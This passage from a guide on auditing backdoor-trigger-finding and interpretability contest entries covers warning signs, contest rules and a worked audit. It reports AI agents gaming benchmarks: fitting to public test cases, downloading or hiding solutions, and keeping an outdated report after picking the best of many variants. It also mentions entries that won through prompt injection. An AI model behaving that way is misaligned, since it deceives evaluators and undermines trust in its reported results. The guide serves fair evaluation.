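The audit ends with an interview of about an hour, held before anyone has reached a verdict. The judge can ask the entrant to predict the result of the substitution test before hearing it, explain where a constant came from, and find the log entry in which the trigger first became a candidate. Good answers show that the entrant understands the method. Poor answers are harder to interpret, because the entrant may be nervous, may be working in a second language, or may have left that part to a teammate.

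### Signs that search did the work

Each of the signs below is a reason to look further, and each has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Success grows with the number of queries but hardly changes when the judge degrades the internals | The internals had already produced a shortlist, which the judge left intact | Degrade the internals at every stage, including the shortlist |
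| The log shows bulk queries before the first analysis of internals | The entrant tried plain search first and it failed | Find the first query that contained the trigger |
| A probe's labels come from the target's outputs | The organisers had revealed some triggers, so the entrant needed no search to get positive examples | Count the queries made before the first positive label |
| The method fails on sealed models | The program crashed, ran out of time or met a new kind of trigger | Read the error logs, and run a public model under the same conditions |
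| The constants suit only the public models | The entrant tuned the method on the practice models, as intended | Change each constant slightly and rerun on sealed models |

TML's entry in the SaTML contest would have shown the first sign, because it used the weights to make a shortlist, then ran its main search using only the model's outputs. zxsimon's work on the Jane Street puzzle would have shown the second, because the team started with brute force.

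Even careful entrants can tune constants to the public models by accident. According to the census, one entrant in ARC's contest tested several thresholds for skipping neurons that barely affected the result. Thresholds between 0.022 and 0.025 did better on the development networks but worse on 24 new ones, so the entrant kept 0.020. An entrant who hadn't tested on new networks would have submitted a worse threshold in good faith.

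Timeouts can look like a failure to generalise. Another entrant cut a set of 65,536 input pairs to 56,000 because the full set, though more accurate in local tests, risked exceeding the time limit on difficult networks. If the entrant had kept the full set and a few sealed networks had timed out, the score would have fallen for a reason unrelated to the method.

Several signs together may be weaker evidence than they seem, because they can share a cause. For example, an entrant who collects many labelled queries at the start, as someone training a probe would, produces both the second and third signs.

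### How contests check entries

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026), combines some of these steps. Entrants write programs that predict whether a language model that solved an olympiad problem would still solve altered versions, such as one with different side lengths for a triangle.

Despite the challenge's name, its rules don't define an interpretability method, and as of 15 May 2026 Štefánik and colleagues accepted black-box statistics as well as model internals. A program could apparently alter the problem, run the model on the new versions and measure how consistent the answers are. That would be a sensible method, and an auditor checking compliance would have no grounds to reject it for ignoring the internals.

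The organisers' early baselines suggest that the choice of signal affects how accurately a method predicts robustness. A probe trained on activations reached 58.4% accuracy (±7.5 points), and a classifier based on the model's confidence as it reasoned reached 69.2% (±10.1 points), compared with 50% for guessing. With these margins of error, the order of the two could still change. A program can often compute confidence from output probabilities alone, although Štefánik and colleagues call the confidence signals internal.

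The organisers run every program on their own servers, without internet access, on problems that stay private. They limit the number of submissions and require a one- or two-page technical report from ranked teams for the compliance check. One rule forbids training on extra labelled data for the kinds of alteration in the final validation set. Running a program can't show what data the entrant trained it on, so the organisers have to learn this from the report or by asking them. The website of Štefánik and colleagues schedules the check for 1 to 15 November 2026, so it has yet to take place. The challenge paper gives partly different dates.

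ARC relies more on expert judgement and awards its algorithmic-contribution prizes at its own discretion. It expects to start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring submissions, and wants each to explain how the method works and how the entrant developed it. An entry that uses sampling can still qualify if it rests on an interesting observation about the networks' structure.

After a phase closes, entrants have an extra week to finish the write-up of their one chosen submission, but they can't submit or regrade code. An entrant who revises the explanation after seeing the score therefore can't change the program to match it. AIcrowd's instructions also welcome failed experiments and ablations, which are tests that remove one component at a time. These help a judge see which parts of the method the entrant has checked.

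ARC encourages the use of language models and asks entrants to disclose how much of the code and text came from them. An entrant who is unsure why the code works should label the explanation as guesswork. ARC suggests wording such as "the LLM gave this explanation, which we did not validate". If ARC notices dubious claims without such a label, it will be more sceptical of the rest of the submission and may skip it, so entrants have a reason to admit uncertainty.

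### When an AI agent did the work

An AI agent can write a search program, run it thousands of times, choose the best version and draft the report. The person who submits the entry may then be describing work they never saw. ARC's contest allows this, and AIcrowd doesn't require entrants to understand code that a language model wrote.

In one case in the census, GPT 5.5 fitted an estimator to the contest's public test cases, which the entrant discovered because a second language model reviewed the work. In the discussion below the census, another entrant credits a feature of OpenAI's coding agent with a jump of 10 to 15 places, "if i remember correctly", but says the AI had clearly not reviewed much of the material it was supposed to read. Neither account suggests that anyone tried to deceive, but neither entrant could have explained the whole method without going back to the records.

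An agent can also produce an impressive result by trying many versions. Suppose an agent writes 200 variants of a method, each of which finds half of all triggers, and tests them on ten practice models. Each variant has about a 1% chance of finding nine or more. If the variants succeed and fail independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 200 does so. The agent reports that variant, and the entrant sees a method that appears to find 90% of triggers but will find about half on sealed models.

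The agent's transcript, which lists each command and its result, is the best record of what happened. The *leaderboard integrity update* from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that tests AI agents on command-line tasks, requires a transcript for every successful run. The Terminal-Bench team uses another agent to check those runs for exploited loopholes, and promised to release it so that entrants could check their own runs before submitting.

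A judging agent could find where the trigger first appears in the transcript and list everything the entrant's agent ran shortly before it, and a person should then read that part of the transcript. The final report is weaker evidence because the entrant's agent may have written it from a summary of a session that ran for days.

### A worked audit

The following contest and entry are invented. The contest uses the model clause from the previous section, with ten practice models, 40 secret ones and a limit of 100,000 queries per model. Entrants know the payloads and that a computer drew each trigger as two different words from a list of 20,000. According to the entry's report, the program reads the trigger from layer 18, where trigger words leave unusual activations, and it found nine of the ten practice triggers.

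The judge collects the files and finds 27 million logged queries to the practice models. The first 1.5 million came before the program saved any activations. The judge draws no conclusion from this suspicious timing because none of those early queries contained a practice trigger.

Tracing the code reveals more. The program runs the model once on each of the 20,000 words and gives each word a score:

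score = a + 8p

Here a measures how unusual the layer-18 activations are, and p measures, on the same scale, how much the word raises the log probability of the payload. The program keeps the 200 best words and tests every ordered pair, which takes 200 × 199 = 39,800 queries. The first 20,000 queries bring the total to 59,800 per model. p uses only outputs and does not appear in the report. When the judge removes a and ranks the words again from the saved scores, an average of 173 of the 200 words stay on the list.

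When the judge reruns the method from scratch, it finds eight of the ten practice triggers, close to the reported nine. On the secret models, it finds 28 of 40, or 70%. A method with a true success rate of 70% has a 15% chance of finding at least nine of ten, so luck could explain the drop from the reported 90%.

In the substitution test, the judge shuffles the values of *a* among the words. The judge also varies how many words the program keeps, to see what effect extra queries have.

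| Words kept | Queries per model | Triggers found, intact | Triggers found, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29,900 | 20 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| 200 (as submitted) | 59,800 | 28 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| 280 | 98,120 | 33 of 40 | 33 of 40 |

Success depends on the number of queries, and shuffling the activations makes almost no difference. The shuffled version finds 27 triggers and the organiser's matched baseline finds 25, so the shuffled version is the better comparison for the submitted one. The submitted version's gain over it is 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −17 to 22, so the entry doesn't meet the rule.

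In the interview, the judge asks the entrant to guess how many triggers the program finds with shuffled activations. The entrant says "almost none" and is surprised by the actual number. An AI agent had run the experiments and written the report, so the judge and the entrant search its transcript together. They learn that the first version used only the activations and found two of the ten practice triggers. On the ninth day the agent added the output term, and the count rose to eight. It then tried 60 weights for that term and kept the one that found nine. The agent had written the report's description of the method on the fifth day, and had since updated only the number of triggers found.

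The judge runs the activation-only version on the secret models, and it finds five of the 40 triggers. A random list of 200 words would contain both trigger words only about once in 10,000 tries, so the activations carry information about the trigger. They add almost nothing once the program also has the output probabilities, perhaps because both reflect the same early signs of the payload. Scoring a word by its activations also takes a query, so the first version didn't save any queries.

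The entry can't win the white-box prize because the judge could not show that model internals contributed. It keeps its 28 triggers in the open ranking, which allows any method. The judge records no misconduct, but the entrant must correct the report and may include the activation-only result as a real but small finding.

If one GPU handles 100 queries a second, all these runs take about 48 hours. At $3 an hour, they cost under $150, not counting the secret models. The judges' time, say 14 hours, would cost several times as much. With a much larger model, the runs would cost more than the judges' time.

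### False accusations

Honest entrants usually outnumber dishonest ones, so even a fairly good warning sign will mostly flag honest entrants. Suppose ten of 100 entries present black-box search as analysis of model internals. A sign that appears in eight of those ten and in nine of the other 90 will flag 17 entries, nine of them honest.

Failing the gain test isn't evidence of dishonesty. If using internals raises a method's success rate from 50% to 70%, an entry tested on 40 secret models would still pass less than half the time, because the interval is so wide. The auditor should therefore report only that the entrant has not shown that internals contributed.

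People can also notice a real problem but mistake its cause. In *Is there any leaked in public leaderboard?*, tereka asked whether the test data had leaked after seeing an entry with perfect accuracy in another AIcrowd contest. The organisers replied that the high scores came from prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that an AI model reads. An accusation should begin with what the judge observed, such as "the score stays the same when we shuffle the activations", and leave the cause open until the entrant has replied.

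The judge's scripts may be wrong. The census describes a Phase 1 entrant whose scripts for accepting or rejecting ideas mislabelled a measure of error, which reversed at least one verdict. The entrant published the raw results next to each verdict so that others could find such mistakes. Organisers could publish theirs in the same way.

### Appeals and partial credit

Before announcing a finding, the judge should send the entrant the evidence, the test code and the results for each model, and allow time for a reply. Someone who took no part in the first audit should hear any appeal. The organiser may have to withhold the secret models until the contest ends, but can run a corrected test for the entrant.

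More data can settle some disputes. When two entries in ARC's contest finish very close together, AIcrowd plans to generate more private networks until the difference is clearer. A backdoor contest could do the same for an entry that narrowly misses the required gain, but the organiser should fix the number of extra models in advance so that nobody can keep testing until they get the result they want. AIcrowd also invites entrants who are unsure about a technique to ask before they submit, which can prevent some disputes.

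Penalties can also depend on the violation. Terminal-Bench gives a run a score of zero if the agent exploited a loophole, for example by finding the solution online. It removes the whole submission if the entrant altered the benchmark to gain an advantage or gave the agent information about specific tasks. Entrants can challenge the judging agent's claims, and the team decides case by case whether an organisation may submit again.

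Terminal-Bench has documented several breaches in tests of coding agents. In some runs, an agent called ForgeCode had downloaded solutions into its own instruction file, and the team changed the scores for those runs to zero. QuantFlow had uploaded the benchmark's test files with its agent, Pilot, and said this was an accident. The team removed the entry and invited QuantFlow to resubmit. OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, OB-1. The team removed that entry too, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. A single penalty would have been too harsh for ForgeCode or too lenient for OpenBlock.

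A contest can also publish which entries it has verified. In the ranking for its AI model track, the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence marks the entries whose process the jury has checked (IOAI, 2026). Organisations can give the jury information in confidence, which helps entrants who don't want to publish their methods.

A backdoor contest could give credit at three levels. An entry would reach the first level by finding triggers on secret models by any method, and the second by finding significantly more than both the matched baseline and the version with scrambled internals. To reach the third, the program would have to identify the trigger from internals and use queries only to confirm it. The entry in the worked audit would stay at the first level. The organiser could then disqualify entries only for false declarations, hidden answers or tampering with the query count,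 and could move an entry up or down if someone later builds a better baseline.
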